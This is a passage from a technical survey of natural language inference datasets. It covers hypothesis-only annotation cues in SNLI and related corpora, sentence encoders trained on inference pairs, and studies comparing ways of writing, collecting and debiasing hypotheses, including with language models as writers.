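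They judged 905 pairs neutral, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments. The other 135 were ambiguous because the answer depended on who or what the sentence was about. For example, one claim dates Sabbir Khan's debut as a director to 2001, while in the retrieved sentence "he" made his directorial debut in 2009. If "he" is Khan, the claim is false, but the sentence alone does not identify who "he" is.

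The team then trained Google's T5-large language model on five NLI datasets, separately and in combination. ANLI has hypotheses that people wrote to fool a model, and FEVER and VitaminC pair claims with Wikipedia evidence.

| Training data | Share of "contradiction" answers that were right | Share of neutral pairs labelled neutral |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8.4% | 22.0% |
| MultiNLI | 10.9% | 42.2% |
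| ANLI | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| VitaminC | 19.6% | 67.4% |
| FEVER | 6.3% | 66.7% |
| All five | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| All except SNLI | 17.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, eight examples in the prompt | 36.8% | 90.5% |

Judging by its scores, the SNLI model labeled about 738 of the 1,008 unambiguous pairs as contradictions, and about 62 of those labels were correct. The FEVER model scored better on neutral pairs but missed most of the real contradictions.

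These rates are worse than a fact-checking system would have in practice, because RefNLI contains only pairs to which another NLI model had already given a definite answer. The comparison between training sets is also confounded, because the test sentences come from Wikipedia, which is closer to ANLI and VitaminC than to captions, and because dropping MultiNLI from the mixture raised the neutral score more than dropping SNLI did, to 71.9%.

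Chen and colleagues got more direct evidence about the assumption by removing entailments and contradictions whose sentences had almost no words in common, since those labels probably depended on assuming both sentences described the same scene. They removed pairs with an overlap below 0.15, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the pair. The SNLI pair about a race car and a lonely road shares only the word "a" out of 17 different words, an overlap of about 0.06, so the filter would remove it. After filtering and rebalancing the labels, the model trained on all five datasets labelled 69.1% of neutral pairs correctly, up from 53.9%, but it identified only 84.8% of the real contradictions, down from 92.4%.

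The filter also removes some of SNLI's all-purpose contradictions, such as "The man is sleeping" for a caption about a man inspecting a uniform. Part of the improvement may therefore come from weakening hypothesis cues, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

False contradictions add up when a system checks many passages. Suppose a model wrongly reports a contradiction for 5% of irrelevant sentences. If its errors are independent, ten irrelevant sentences will produce at least one false contradiction about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A system that rejects a claim whenever the model reports a contradiction would reject many true claims. It needs a separate check that the passage and the claim concern the same thing, and a way to report when this is unclear. Gemini's results suggest that large language models handle this better than fine-tuned ones, although the version tested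 dates from 2023 and still got most of its contradictions wrong.

### Language that captions leave out

MultiNLI allows a different test, because it differs from SNLI mainly in where its premises come from. These are some of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results:

| Model | MultiNLI score after training on SNLI | MultiNLI score after training on MultiNLI | SNLI score after training on MultiNLI | SNLI score after training on SNLI |
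|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 55.7% | 73.1% | 63.8% | 86.1% |
| ESIM | 59.2% | 76.8% | 66.4% | 88.0% |
| BERT | 75.5% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 90.4% |

The paper concludes that training on several genres helps, because BERT scored 14.9 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI after training on SNLI, but only 3.6 points lower on SNLI than on MultiNLI after training on MultiNLI. These comparisons are between different tests, and SNLI is the easier one. Compared with a BERT trained on the target dataset, the model trained on the other dataset scored 8.5 points lower on MultiNLI and 10.0 points lower on SNLI. All six models show this pattern, so the results do not show that training on MultiNLI prepares a model better for captions than training on captions prepares it for MultiNLI.

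Williams and colleagues have better evidence that captions are unusual. They trained ESIM on five of MultiNLI's genres, including fiction and telephone calls. It scored 72.3% on new pairs from those genres and 72.1% on five genres it had never seen, including letters and face-to-face conversation. They also trained a simple model that adds up word vectors, using either one MultiNLI genre at a time or a similar number of SNLI pairs. The SNLI version did worse on every genre than a version trained on any single MultiNLI genre.

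Their counts show what a model trained on captions seldom meets. The table gives the share of development pairs that contain each feature.

| Feature | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verbs ("should", "might") | under 1% | 28% |
| Belief verbs ("know", "think") | under 1% | 19% |
| Discourse markers ("however", "thus") | under 1% | 14% |
| Interjections, common in dialogue | under 1% | 5% |
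| Negation | 5% | 31% |
| Time words ("then", "today", names of months) | 19% | 36% |

These features do not seem hard in themselves, since ESIM trained on MultiNLI did about as well on pairs with modal or belief verbs as on the rest. A model trained on SNLI has had almost no examples from which to learn that "She thinks the shop is open" does not entail that the shop is open.

A method can also look better on captions than it will elsewhere. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) tests a system that breaks sentences into three-part facts, such as "man – holds – guitar", before judging the inference. Using these facts instead of the full text lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI and 14 points on ANLI, where the answer often depends on a date, a number or a subordinate clause.

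### Keeping the encoder and discarding the classifier

The most successful reuse of SNLI ignores its labels once training is over. A sentence encoder is a network that turns one sentence into a vector without seeing any other sentence. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, trained the encoder InferSent this way:

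1. Run the premise and the hypothesis through the same network, producing vectors *u* and *v*.
2. Give a classifier both vectors, their element-by-element product and the absolute difference |*u* − *v*|.
3. Adjust the classifier and the network until the classifier predicts SNLI's labels well.
4. Discard the classifier and keep the network.

Conneau et al. (2017) trained a sentence encoder on SNLI. For each new task, they left the encoder unchanged and trained a small classifier on its vectors. They mainly compared it with SkipThought, an encoder trained to predict the neighbouring sentences in books.

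| Encoder | SICK entailment | Product reviews | Similarity of sentence pairs (correlation with human ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkipThought | 82.3% | 80.1% | 0.29 |
| InferSent's network with no training | 83.4% | 81.3% | 0.39 |
| InferSent trained on SNLI | 86.3% | 84.6% | 0.68 |
| InferSent trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 86.3% | 86.3% | 0.70 |

InferSent trained on 570,000 sentence pairs in less than a day, whereas the best version of SkipThought took a month to train on 64 million sentences. InferSent's gains on classification look smaller when compared with the second row, a network with random weights that reads ready-made word vectors. That network beat SkipThought on all three tasks, and training on SNLI added about three points to its score on SICK and on product reviews. The large gain was in similarity, where the similarity between sentence vectors is compared directly with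 human ratings and nothing is trained on top of the vectors. SkipThought stayed ahead on some other tasks, such as sorting questions by type.

InferSent's 86.3% on SICK also beat the 80.8% that Bowman and colleagues reached by continuing to train their whole network. Conneau and colleagues think this is because a small classifier has fewer parameters to learn from SICK's few thousand pairs.

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, applied the idea to BERT, mainly to save time. BERT normally reads two sentences together, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million runs, which they estimated would take 65 hours. Computing one vector per sentence takes 10,000 runs, and comparing the vectors is quick, so the whole search takes about five seconds.

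Averaging BERT's own output vectors gave a mean correlation of 54.8 over seven similarity tests, where 100 is perfect. This was below the 61.3 from averaging older word vectors. After less than 20 minutes of training on the labels of SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT's mean rose to 74.9.

### Pulling entailments together and pushing contradictions apart

In Sentence-BERT, the labels shape the vectors only indirectly, through a classifier. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, used them directly. Their method, contrastive learning, moves the vector of a premise *p* towards that of its entailed hypothesis *e*, and away from its contradictory hypothesis *c* and every hypothesis written for the other premises in the batch. For premise *i*, training reduces

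−log [ exp(sim(*p*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(sim(*p*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)/τ) + exp(sim(*p*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)/τ) ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the method separates near and distant sentences. The value is small when the premise is much closer to its own entailment than to anything else.

They also tried replacing the entailment pairs with other pairs to find out which kind of data helps. The scores are correlations with human similarity ratings on a development set.

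| Pairs pulled together | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Each sentence with itself, with random noise in the network (no labelled data) | 82.5 |
| Two captions of the same photo, from Flickr30k | 81.5 |
| Contradictions from SNLI and MultiNLI | 77.5 |
| Neutral pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI | 82.6 |
| Entailments from SNLI and MultiNLI | 84.1 |
| Entailments, using all 314,000 pairs | 84.9 |
| All entailments, with contradictions pushed apart | 86.2 |

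The second to fifth rows use equal numbers of pairs. Training on captions of the same photo gave slightly worse results than using no labelled data, so the benefit comes from the hypotheses that workers wrote, not from the photos. The researchers point out that an entailed hypothesis usually shares few words with its premise. The overlap was 39%, compared with 60% for duplicate questions from the website Quora, so the encoder has to learn that differently worded sentences can be close in meaning.

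Across the seven standard tests, training on the labelled pairs raised the mean correlation from 76.3 to 81.6. The gain was largest on SICK's relatedness scores, at 8.2 points, and was only 2.3 points on two of the other tests. SICK's sentences also come from captions, so including it in the average probably overstates how well an encoder trained partly on captions handles other text.

### Encoders in 2025 and 2026

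General-purpose embedding models, trained on many kinds of data, have since replaced these encoders, but the pairs are still part of the training data. *Position* (2025) reports that NLI data is still widely used to train such models, alongside search, question-answering and similarity data, but argues that this data as a whole rewards surface similarity over implied meaning. *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) describes converting the three labels into numerical similarity scores so that the pairs can be combined with other data.

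The pairs are especially useful for languages with little labelled data. For African languages, *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) builds cross-lingual training data from SNLI and MultiNLI, using entailments as pairs to pull together and contradictions as pairs to push apart. *TurkEmbed* (2025) trains on Turkish translations of both datasets. Its model scored 0.935 on the translated NLI test, against 0.876 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger general model. That result partly reflects training and testing on the same kind of pairs. On Turkish similarity ratings, its correlation was 0.813, slightly below the 0.834 of an earlier, smaller-scale Turkish model.

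SNLI and SICK are also still used as tests. *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) trains and evaluates its systems on SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK. Training on all three avoids the mismatch between SNLI's labels and SICK's, but the scores are then weak evidence of how a model would perform on text from a source it has not seen.

### Useful vectors and shortcuts from the same pairs

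Training on SNLI strengthens anything in the network that helps predict the labels. Representing a dog as a kind of animal helps, and so does associating sleeping in a hypothesis with contradiction. To use that association, the encoder has to record that the sentence is about sleeping, which is true and useful. The association itself can be stored mostly in the classifier, which users of InferSent and Sentence-BERT discard. This would explain why classifiers trained on SNLI do poorly on SICK while encoders trained on it do well there.

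InferSent's errors in the word-order tests by Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that discarding the classifier probably does not remove every shortcut. A longer follow-up, *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), argues that a network like InferSent starts with almost no built-in knowledge of sentence structure, so what its vectors represent depends largely on the training pairs.

Conneau and colleagues saw signs of the same trade-off when they compared network designs. A network that could give some words more weight than others scored 82.5% on SNLI, while one that averaged over the whole sentence scored 78.2%. But the first network did slightly worse on the other tasks, and the researchers suspect that it had adapted too closely to SNLI's biases.

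SimCSE has no classifier to discard, so its vectors may be more exposed to cues in the hypothesis alone. Contradictory hypotheses appear in training only as sentences to push away from premises. The encoder could therefore reduce its training error by placing sentences with "nobody" or "sleeping" far from all premises, regardless of their content. Average scores on similarity tests would probably not reveal this. A direct check would compare such sentences with captions that describe somebody asleep.

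## Changing how the hypotheses are written

Dataset builders can try to reduce the cues in hypotheses by changing the premises, the instructions, the writers' pay or who does the writing. Most of the changes researchers have tried lowered the hypothesis-only score, but few produced better training data. Having language models do SNLI's original writing task raised the score sharply.

Each hypothesis-only score needs a control from the same study, because the score also depends on the classifier and the amount of training data. On MultiNLI, fastText reaches 53.9% from the hypotheses alone. RoBERTa, a larger model, reaches 62.0%, according to *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020).

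### More varied premises

MultiNLI kept SNLI's writing task but took its premises from ten genres, including travel guides, fiction and fundraising letters. Williams and colleagues hired 387 people and wrote five versions of the instructions, with different example sentences for each genre.

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText on the hypotheses alone. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on genres in the training set and 52.3% on the others, compared with 67.0% on SNLI. Its lead over the majority-class baseline fell from 33 points to between 17 and 19. MultiNLI differs from SNLI in its source texts, and words like "outdoors" and "sleeping" are of little use for government reports. Its workers also no longer all saw the example about two dogs in a field. Because MultiNLI made both changes at once, their effects cannot be separated using these scores.

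One comparison suggests that the variety of genres matters. In the 2020 study, a hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on 8,500 MultiNLI pairs scored 56.8% when the pairs came from all the training genres and 63.7% when they came only from government documents. Each model was tested on the kind of text it had trained on, so the gap may instead arise because government writing is more formulaic.

Negation was still associated with contradiction after the premises changed. In the mixed sample, 407 of the 461 hypotheses containing "no" were contradictions. The extra variety did not lower label quality. Validators confirmed the author's label for 92.6% of pairs, compared with 91.2% in SNLI.

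### Giving the writer something to edit

Bowman and colleagues then tested four changes to the writing task. Nineteen professional annotators wrote 8,500 training pairs under each version, using premises from Wikipedia. In the ordinary version, they wrote three sentences from scratch. In two of the changed versions, they could edit a sentence already in the text box, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence found by a search program. Another version used a whole paragraph as the premise.

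The last column below gives RoBERTa's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, after training on the new pairs and then on each task. Without the new pairs, RoBERTa averaged 67.3.

| Writing task | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write from scratch | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph as premise | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 |
| Edit a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 |
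| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 |

Editing a copy removed most of the cues because all three hypotheses start from the same text. One annotator turned a sentence about promoting Deaf people's rights into a contradiction by changing "promote" to "demote". In the sentences written from scratch, "never" had been a strong sign of contradiction (231 of 255 uses), but no word was nearly as informative in the edited ones. Each validation set had only a few hundred pairs, and the labels were not checked a second time. Still, noisier labels cannot explain the result, because accuracy fell by only two points when models were given both sentences but by more than 17 when they were given only the hypothesis.

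The remaining version showed annotators a second, similar premise and asked them to write one sentence true only of the first premise and one false only of the first. The team could not find an intuitive way to ask for neutral sentences, so this version has two labels. Its hypothesis-only score was 56.9%, compared with 62.4% for a two-label sample of MultiNLI.

All four changes produced worse training data for other tasks than writing from scratch. The result also held for a second model, XLNet. It is more convincing because the annotators worked on the versions one after another, so those working on the later ones had received more feedback. Editing did not save time either, since every version took three to four minutes per premise. The team concluded that the changes might suit test sets, but that for training data the cues are "a tolerable side-effect" of the creativity that open-ended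 writing allows.

### Finding pairs instead of writing them

Vania and colleagues collected sentence pairs automatically and had crowdworkers only label them. One method searched news or Wikipedia for pairs of similar sentences. The other took matching Wikipedia sentences in English and another language, such as German or Japanese, and machine-translated the foreign one. Labelling is cheaper than writing, so the same money (about $1,800 for each news dataset and $1,450 for each Wikipedia one) bought roughly twice as many pairs as in a control group that wrote hypotheses.

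| Method and source | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label | Word overlap, entailments | Word overlap, contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, news | 47.8% | 38.1% | 23.5% | 18.4% |
| Written, Wikipedia | 32.1% | 35.5% | 31.2% | 23.4% |
| Similar sentences, news | 38.8% | 44.3% | 46.6% | 21.8% |
| Similar sentences, Wikipedia | 44.6% | 45.0% | 52.7% | 31.7% |
| Translated, Wikipedia | 32.4% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 20.0% |

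A hypothesis-only model beat the most frequent label only on the written news pairs. This is weak evidence that the other pairs are free of cues, because no training set had more than about 6,600 pairs, and the team doubts that the scores are informative. The overlap columns show that the automatic methods strengthened word overlap, the cue that SICK is known for. In the similar news sentences, entailed pairs shared more than twice as many of their words as contradictions did.

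The automatically found pairs also had noisier labels. Five annotators failed to reach a majority on 12% to 16% of the found test pairs, compared with 10% to 13% of the written ones. Training RoBERTa on the found pairs before five other language tasks lowered its average score on those tasks by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while training it first on the written pairs changed the average by less than a point either way.

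### Linguists who watch the data arrive

SNLI's creators updated their advice page during collection to discourage repetition. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested a much more systematic version of this. Three groups of about 30 to 37 crowdworkers wrote hypotheses for sentences from *Slate* magazine over five weekly rounds. One group got only the standard instructions. For the other two, linguists examined each round's pairs and banned five to seven more words under each label, choosing those most strongly tied to it. They also offered bonuses of 5 to 10 cents for optional challenges, such as using none of the premise's words or reversing who did what to whom. One of these two groups could also talk to the linguists in a chat room.

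Hypothesis-only accuracy stayed above chance in all three groups and rose as the training data grew, but it rose significantly less in the two groups with linguists (p = 0.049). The pairs from those two groups were also harder for a RoBERTa model trained only on MultiNLI, which scored 82% and 84% on them and 87% on the control group's pairs. Word overlap was slightly less informative in the groups with linguists. A classifier given only the overlap beat the baseline by 8.1 and 6.9 points on their pairs, compared with 9.5 points on the control group's.

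These gains did not carry over to other data. Which of the three sets a model was trained on made little difference to its performance on MultiNLI pairs from other genres or on the adversarial pairs described below. The challenges also made labelling harder, and kappa fell from 0.71 to about 0.64.

A pair cost $0.378 in the control group, about $0.50 with linguists and about $0.60 with the chat room. The chat room had no measurable benefit. Most of the increase paid for the linguists' time, which was 10 to 12 hours a week without the chat room, and only a small part went to the crowdworkers. The extra cost per pair should therefore shrink if each round collects more pairs.

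### Paying writers to fool a model

The linguists had to notice each pattern before they could ban it. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) instead used a model to detect predictable sentences. A writer received a short passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to fit, and immediately saw the model's answer. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, other people checked the writer's label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new pairs and repeated the process.

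The table shows how RoBERTa did on each round's test set after training only on the pairs from all three rounds. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Round | Model to fool | Average tries | Seconds per verified pair | Hypothesis only | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 3.4 | 199 | 51.0% | 71.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 6.4 | 355 | 42.6% | 43.3% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | 6.4 | 284 | 41.5% | 43.0% |

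The low hypothesis-only scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the test pairs. Each test set contains only pairs that the model got wrong, which removed most pairs in which a familiar cue gave away the right answer. Hypothesis-only training on SNLI and MultiNLI did not help on these test sets, where it gave scores of 29% to 33%. The training set, however, also includes the pairs that the model got right, whose labels nobody checked, and fewer than one in ten of all the pairs were verified model errors.

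In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa scored less than two points higher with the premise than with the hypothesis alone, because the pairs were too hard for it even with the premise. A gap this small usually suggests instead that the hypothesis gives the label away.

The method is slow. A verified pair took nearly five minutes on average, while the annotators in the 2020 study wrote three hypotheses in three to four minutes. The method also changes the task, since 58% of the development pairs that an expert examined needed outside knowledge or additional facts. Adding the pairs to RoBERTa's training raised its accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its accuracy on SNLI's Hard subset rose only from 84.5% to 84.7%. Even so, Nie and colleagues collected a test that the best models of the time failed.

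### Machine drafts and human labels

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, had a language model write both sentences and people decide the label. They built the dataset in four steps:

1. Train RoBERTa on MultiNLI and find the quarter of the training pairs on which its confidence in the right answer varied most during training.
2. Group each of these pairs with the four others that the model represented most similarly, all with the same label, and ask GPT-3 to write new pairs like them.
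3. Keep the half of the new pairs on which the model was least settled.
4. Have two crowdworkers label each remaining pair, with the option of revising or discarding it.

For step 3, the researchers went back to the versions of the model saved after each pass through the training data and calculated

σ(*x*) = max over labels *y* of SD[ *p*₁(*y* | *x*), …, *p*_E(*y* | *x*) ]

where *p*ₑ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives label *y* to pair *x* after pass *e*, *E* is the number of passes and SD is the standard deviation. A high value means that the model kept changing its mind about at least one label.

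One group of examples included a premise that parts had a 5% probability of being free of defects and a hypothesis that they had a 95% chance of having a defect. GPT-3 responded with a pair that used the same reasoning on a different subject: "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

The final dataset has 107,885 pairs. With the labels balanced, fastText scored 41.6% when given only the hypotheses, compared with 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size, but it scored 42.9% when given only the premises. MultiNLI avoids this by pairing each premise with all three labels, whereas GPT-3 wrote a new premise for each pair. Some words, such as "second" and "was", still predicted the label, but they were mostly different from MultiNLI's and harder to explain.

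Training RoBERTa on WANLI instead of MultiNLI raised its accuracy on all eight outside tests, although WANLI is about a quarter of the size. Accuracy on HANS, which tests for word-overlap shortcuts, rose from 78.1% to 89.3%. None of the methods above improved results so broadly. Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the steps separately, so the improvement may come from the choice of difficult examples, the variety of GPT-3's output, the filter or the human labels.

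GPT-3 was poor at writing contradictions. The examples it received were balanced, but people labelled only 15% of its pairs as contradictions. Reviewers discarded or rejected about 9% of the pairs and revised only 3.5% of the rest. In pilot tests, reviewers who revised freely had brought back the familiar cues, so the researchers asked for minimal changes.

### SNLI's task with language models as writers

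Proebsting and Poliak used language models more simply, as replacements for SNLI's crowdworkers. They gave each model a caption and SNLI's original instructions, including the two-dogs example, and asked for the three sentences in a fixed format. GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) each wrote hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions, producing 133,629 training pairs per model. Proebsting and Poliak then labelled 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and compared their labels with the intended ones. They dropped a fourth model, Google's PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

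| Writer | Labels judged correct | Entailments judged correct | Contradictions judged correct | Hypothesis-only BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowdworkers | 92.7% | 87% | 96% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 73% | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral | 83.7% | 70% | 90% | 86% |

GPT-4's labels were at least as accurate as the crowdworkers', but BERT could predict nearly all of them without the captions. A Naive Bayes classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each machine-written set, far higher than it reached with ten words on SNLI.

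The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. By comparison, "sleeping", the best-known cue in SNLI, occurs in about 3% of that dataset's contradictions. The models also copied words from their instructions. Llama 2's sentences with "catch", which came from the example about puppies and a stick, were almost always neutral, and 91% of Mistral's hypotheses with "couch" were contradictions.

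An earlier version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gives the full results for BERT classifiers trained on one writer's hypotheses and tested on another's:

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
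| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

A classifier that had learned the crowdworkers' habits did better on GPT-4's sentences than on the crowdworkers' own. GPT-4 apparently uses many of the same strategies, but more consistently. Copying does not explain this, because GPT-4's hypotheses shared only about a fifth of their words, on average, with the SNLI hypotheses for the same caption and label. The researchers also read thousands of the machine-written hypotheses and found they were not paraphrases of SNLI's.

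Using language models instead of crowdworkers to write the hypotheses did not remove the gender stereotypes either. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "woman" tended to appear with "bikini", "baking" and "cookies", and "man" with "suit" and "mowing". In Mistral's, "men" was associated with boxing and fighting. The models' hypotheses mentioned race much less often than the crowdworkers' did, and the researchers found no clear racial stereotypes in the models' hypotheses.

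### One caption, four writers

The premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" shows how these habits look in practice.

| Label | SNLI crowdworker | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are two women outdoors." | "There are people outdoors." | "There are people in nature." | "People are outdoors." |
| Contradiction | "There are two women in the living room." | "A couple is having a picnic in a park." | "The women are shopping for clothes." | "Two women are swimming in a pool." |

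The crowdworker's two sentences have the same structure and differ only in the place, so a classifier has to rely on "outdoors" and "living room". All three models replaced the women with "people" in the entailment, which made it true of far more captions. GPT-4's entailment contains "outdoors", and 97% of its hypotheses with that word are entailments. Its contradiction contains "swimming", and 92% of its hypotheses with that word are contradictions. Mistral's entailment begins with "There" and its contradiction with "The". In its dataset, "There" alone indicates entailment 99% of the time, and "The" alone indicates contradiction 81% of the time.

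All the labels are reasonable if both sentences describe the same scene. Llama 2's contradiction is the least clear, since two women hiking could be a couple who stopped for a picnic.

### Why correct sentences can be easy to predict

As with SNLI's validators, checking labels one pair at a time does not reveal predictability, which depends on how often the writer reuses the same hypotheses under the same label. If *P*(*h*, *y*) is the share of pairs with hypothesis *h* and label *y*, the best accuracy that any hypothesis-only classifier could reach on a dataset is

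Σ over *h* of max over *y* of *P*(*h*, *y*)

If a writer used "People are outdoors" as the entailment and "People are swimming in a pool" as the contradiction for every caption about hiking or cycling, this limit would be 100% for those pairs, even though every label would be correct.

Sentences like these are a safe choice for a writer who wants to be right, because they work for almost any caption. GPT-4 may have got all its checked contradictions right partly because it kept producing them. The three models rank in the same order by correct labels as by predictability, although three models are too few to establish a rule.

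SNLI's roughly 2,500 crowdworkers had different writing habits, which probably helped too, and its advice page told them not to reuse a sentence. A language model that sees one caption at a time has no access to the sentences it wrote for earlier ones, so it can't avoid repeating them. Proebsting and Poliak also used settings that exclude the least likely next words, which makes the output more uniform. They tried only one prompt, and their models date from 2023, so the 96% is not an estimate for current models or better instructions.

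### Choosing a writer and instructions

WANLI and the GPT-4 version of SNLI were both written with language models, but their hypothesis-only scores are very different. The scores are not directly comparable because the classifiers and source text differ, but Naive Bayes scored 92% on GPT-4's hypotheses even though it is simpler than the fastText classifier used on WANLI. The gap is most likely because GPT-3, which was used for WANLI, was given a different group of examples for each request, and people then decided the labels. A builder who uses a language model should therefore vary the examples and the kind of inference requested, and should not assume that correct labels mean varied sentences. The first few thousand pairs are enough to reveal a repeated phrase like "swimming in a pool", so the builder can change the prompt before paying for the rest.

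When people write the hypotheses, varying the premises is probably the best first step, since it lowered the hypothesis-only score without hurting agreement. Checking the data between rounds also helps, and costs less per pair in a large project. Whether to use stricter measures depends on what the data is for. Cues in a test set inflate the scores, so it may be worth having writers edit the premise, or paying them to fool a model. For training data, models did better on other tasks when the hypotheses were written from scratch than when they were edited from the premise, even though writing from scratch left more cues.

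However the hypotheses are written, the builder should also test whether the premise alone or the word overlap between the two sentences predicts the label. WANLI had a cue in its premises, and the automatically paired sentences had one in their word overlap. A hypothesis-only test would not have detected either cue.

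## Correcting for the cues after the data is collected

Researchers who already have a dataset can delete pairs from it, add edited ones, or change how a model trains on it. Each correction requires deciding which patterns are faults. Gururangan and colleagues noted that no single pair in SNLI is wrong because of its cues. The word "animal" is a sign of entailment in SNLI partly because dogs are animals, and a model ought to learn that. The fault is that SNLI has too few pairs in which "animal" appears in a hypothesis that does not follow from the premise.

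### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in a task meant to test language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label, because the rest of the text can always change what the word contributes. Film reviewers who write "amazing" usually liked the film, but a competent reader also understands a sarcastic "amazing". By this standard, each of SNLI's three labels should apply to a third of the pairs containing any given word.

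Their test for departures from this is a z-score:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and *p*₀ is one third. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and some will look unbalanced by chance, so the team divided its significance level of 0.01 by 28,000. A word then needs a *z* of about 5 to count as a cue. The first two rows below use Proebsting and Poliak's counts, and the last two are invented.

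| Word | Occurrences | Share with one label | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping" | 1,747 | 84% | 45 |
| "Humans" | 128 | 95% | 15 |
| A common word | 10,000 | 36% | 5.7 |
| A rarer word | 1,000 | 36% | 1.8 |

The common word would rank low by PMI, because 36% is barely above a third. In SNLI itself, the words with the highest *z* for neutral are "for" and "to". Such weak cues seem to affect models too. Gardner and colleagues trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it single words as input. Its probability of entailment was 14.7 points higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* for entailment than for the 50 with the lowest. The gap was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, so these figures are only a rough guide to what happens in whole sentences.

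Collecting more data in the same way does not weaken the cues. Suppose there are two labels, and writers discard a fraction *r* of the sentences in which a word appears with the less obvious label. The word then has the obvious label in 1/(2 − *r*) of its occurrences, or two thirds when *r* is a half, however many sentences people write.

Several researchers think the principle is too strict. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that words can predict labels even when nobody has been careless. Some word will be informative unless phrases like "wasn't" are exactly as common as "was" in both good and bad reviews. Eisenstein would worry mainly about words that could change without changing the label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts a good review, but replacing it with "sushi" leaves the opinion the same,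 whereas replacing "delicious" changes it. No statistic can tell these two kinds of words apart without knowledge of the task.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, apply a similar distinction to inference. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", and nobody could label the pair without knowing whether the hypothesis contains "not". The word is necessary for the label but not sufficient, so a model should use it and errs only when it ignores the rest of the pair. Most of SNLI's best-known cues, including "sleeping", seem to be of this kind.

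Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing individual words does not remove all shortcuts. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can memorise the four phrases and then mislabel "not very good". Balancing pairs of words, then triples, and so on up to whole sentences would eventually leave nothing to learn. They add that people rely on defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy, and that models should have them too.

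These objections are stronger against using the principle to design training data than against using it to flag possible problems. A high *z* is a good reason to look at a word, but it is not enough to decide whether to remove it.

### Deleting pairs

The simplest correction is to delete pairs whose label a cue gives away, but this can create a new cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports that the phrase "no one" occurs 733 times in SNLI's training data, and that 93% of those pairs are contradictions. Deleting all of these contradictions would leave about 51 pairs, all labeled entailment or neutral, so "no one" would become a cue for those two labels. Gururangan and colleagues warned of the same problem with the word "no".

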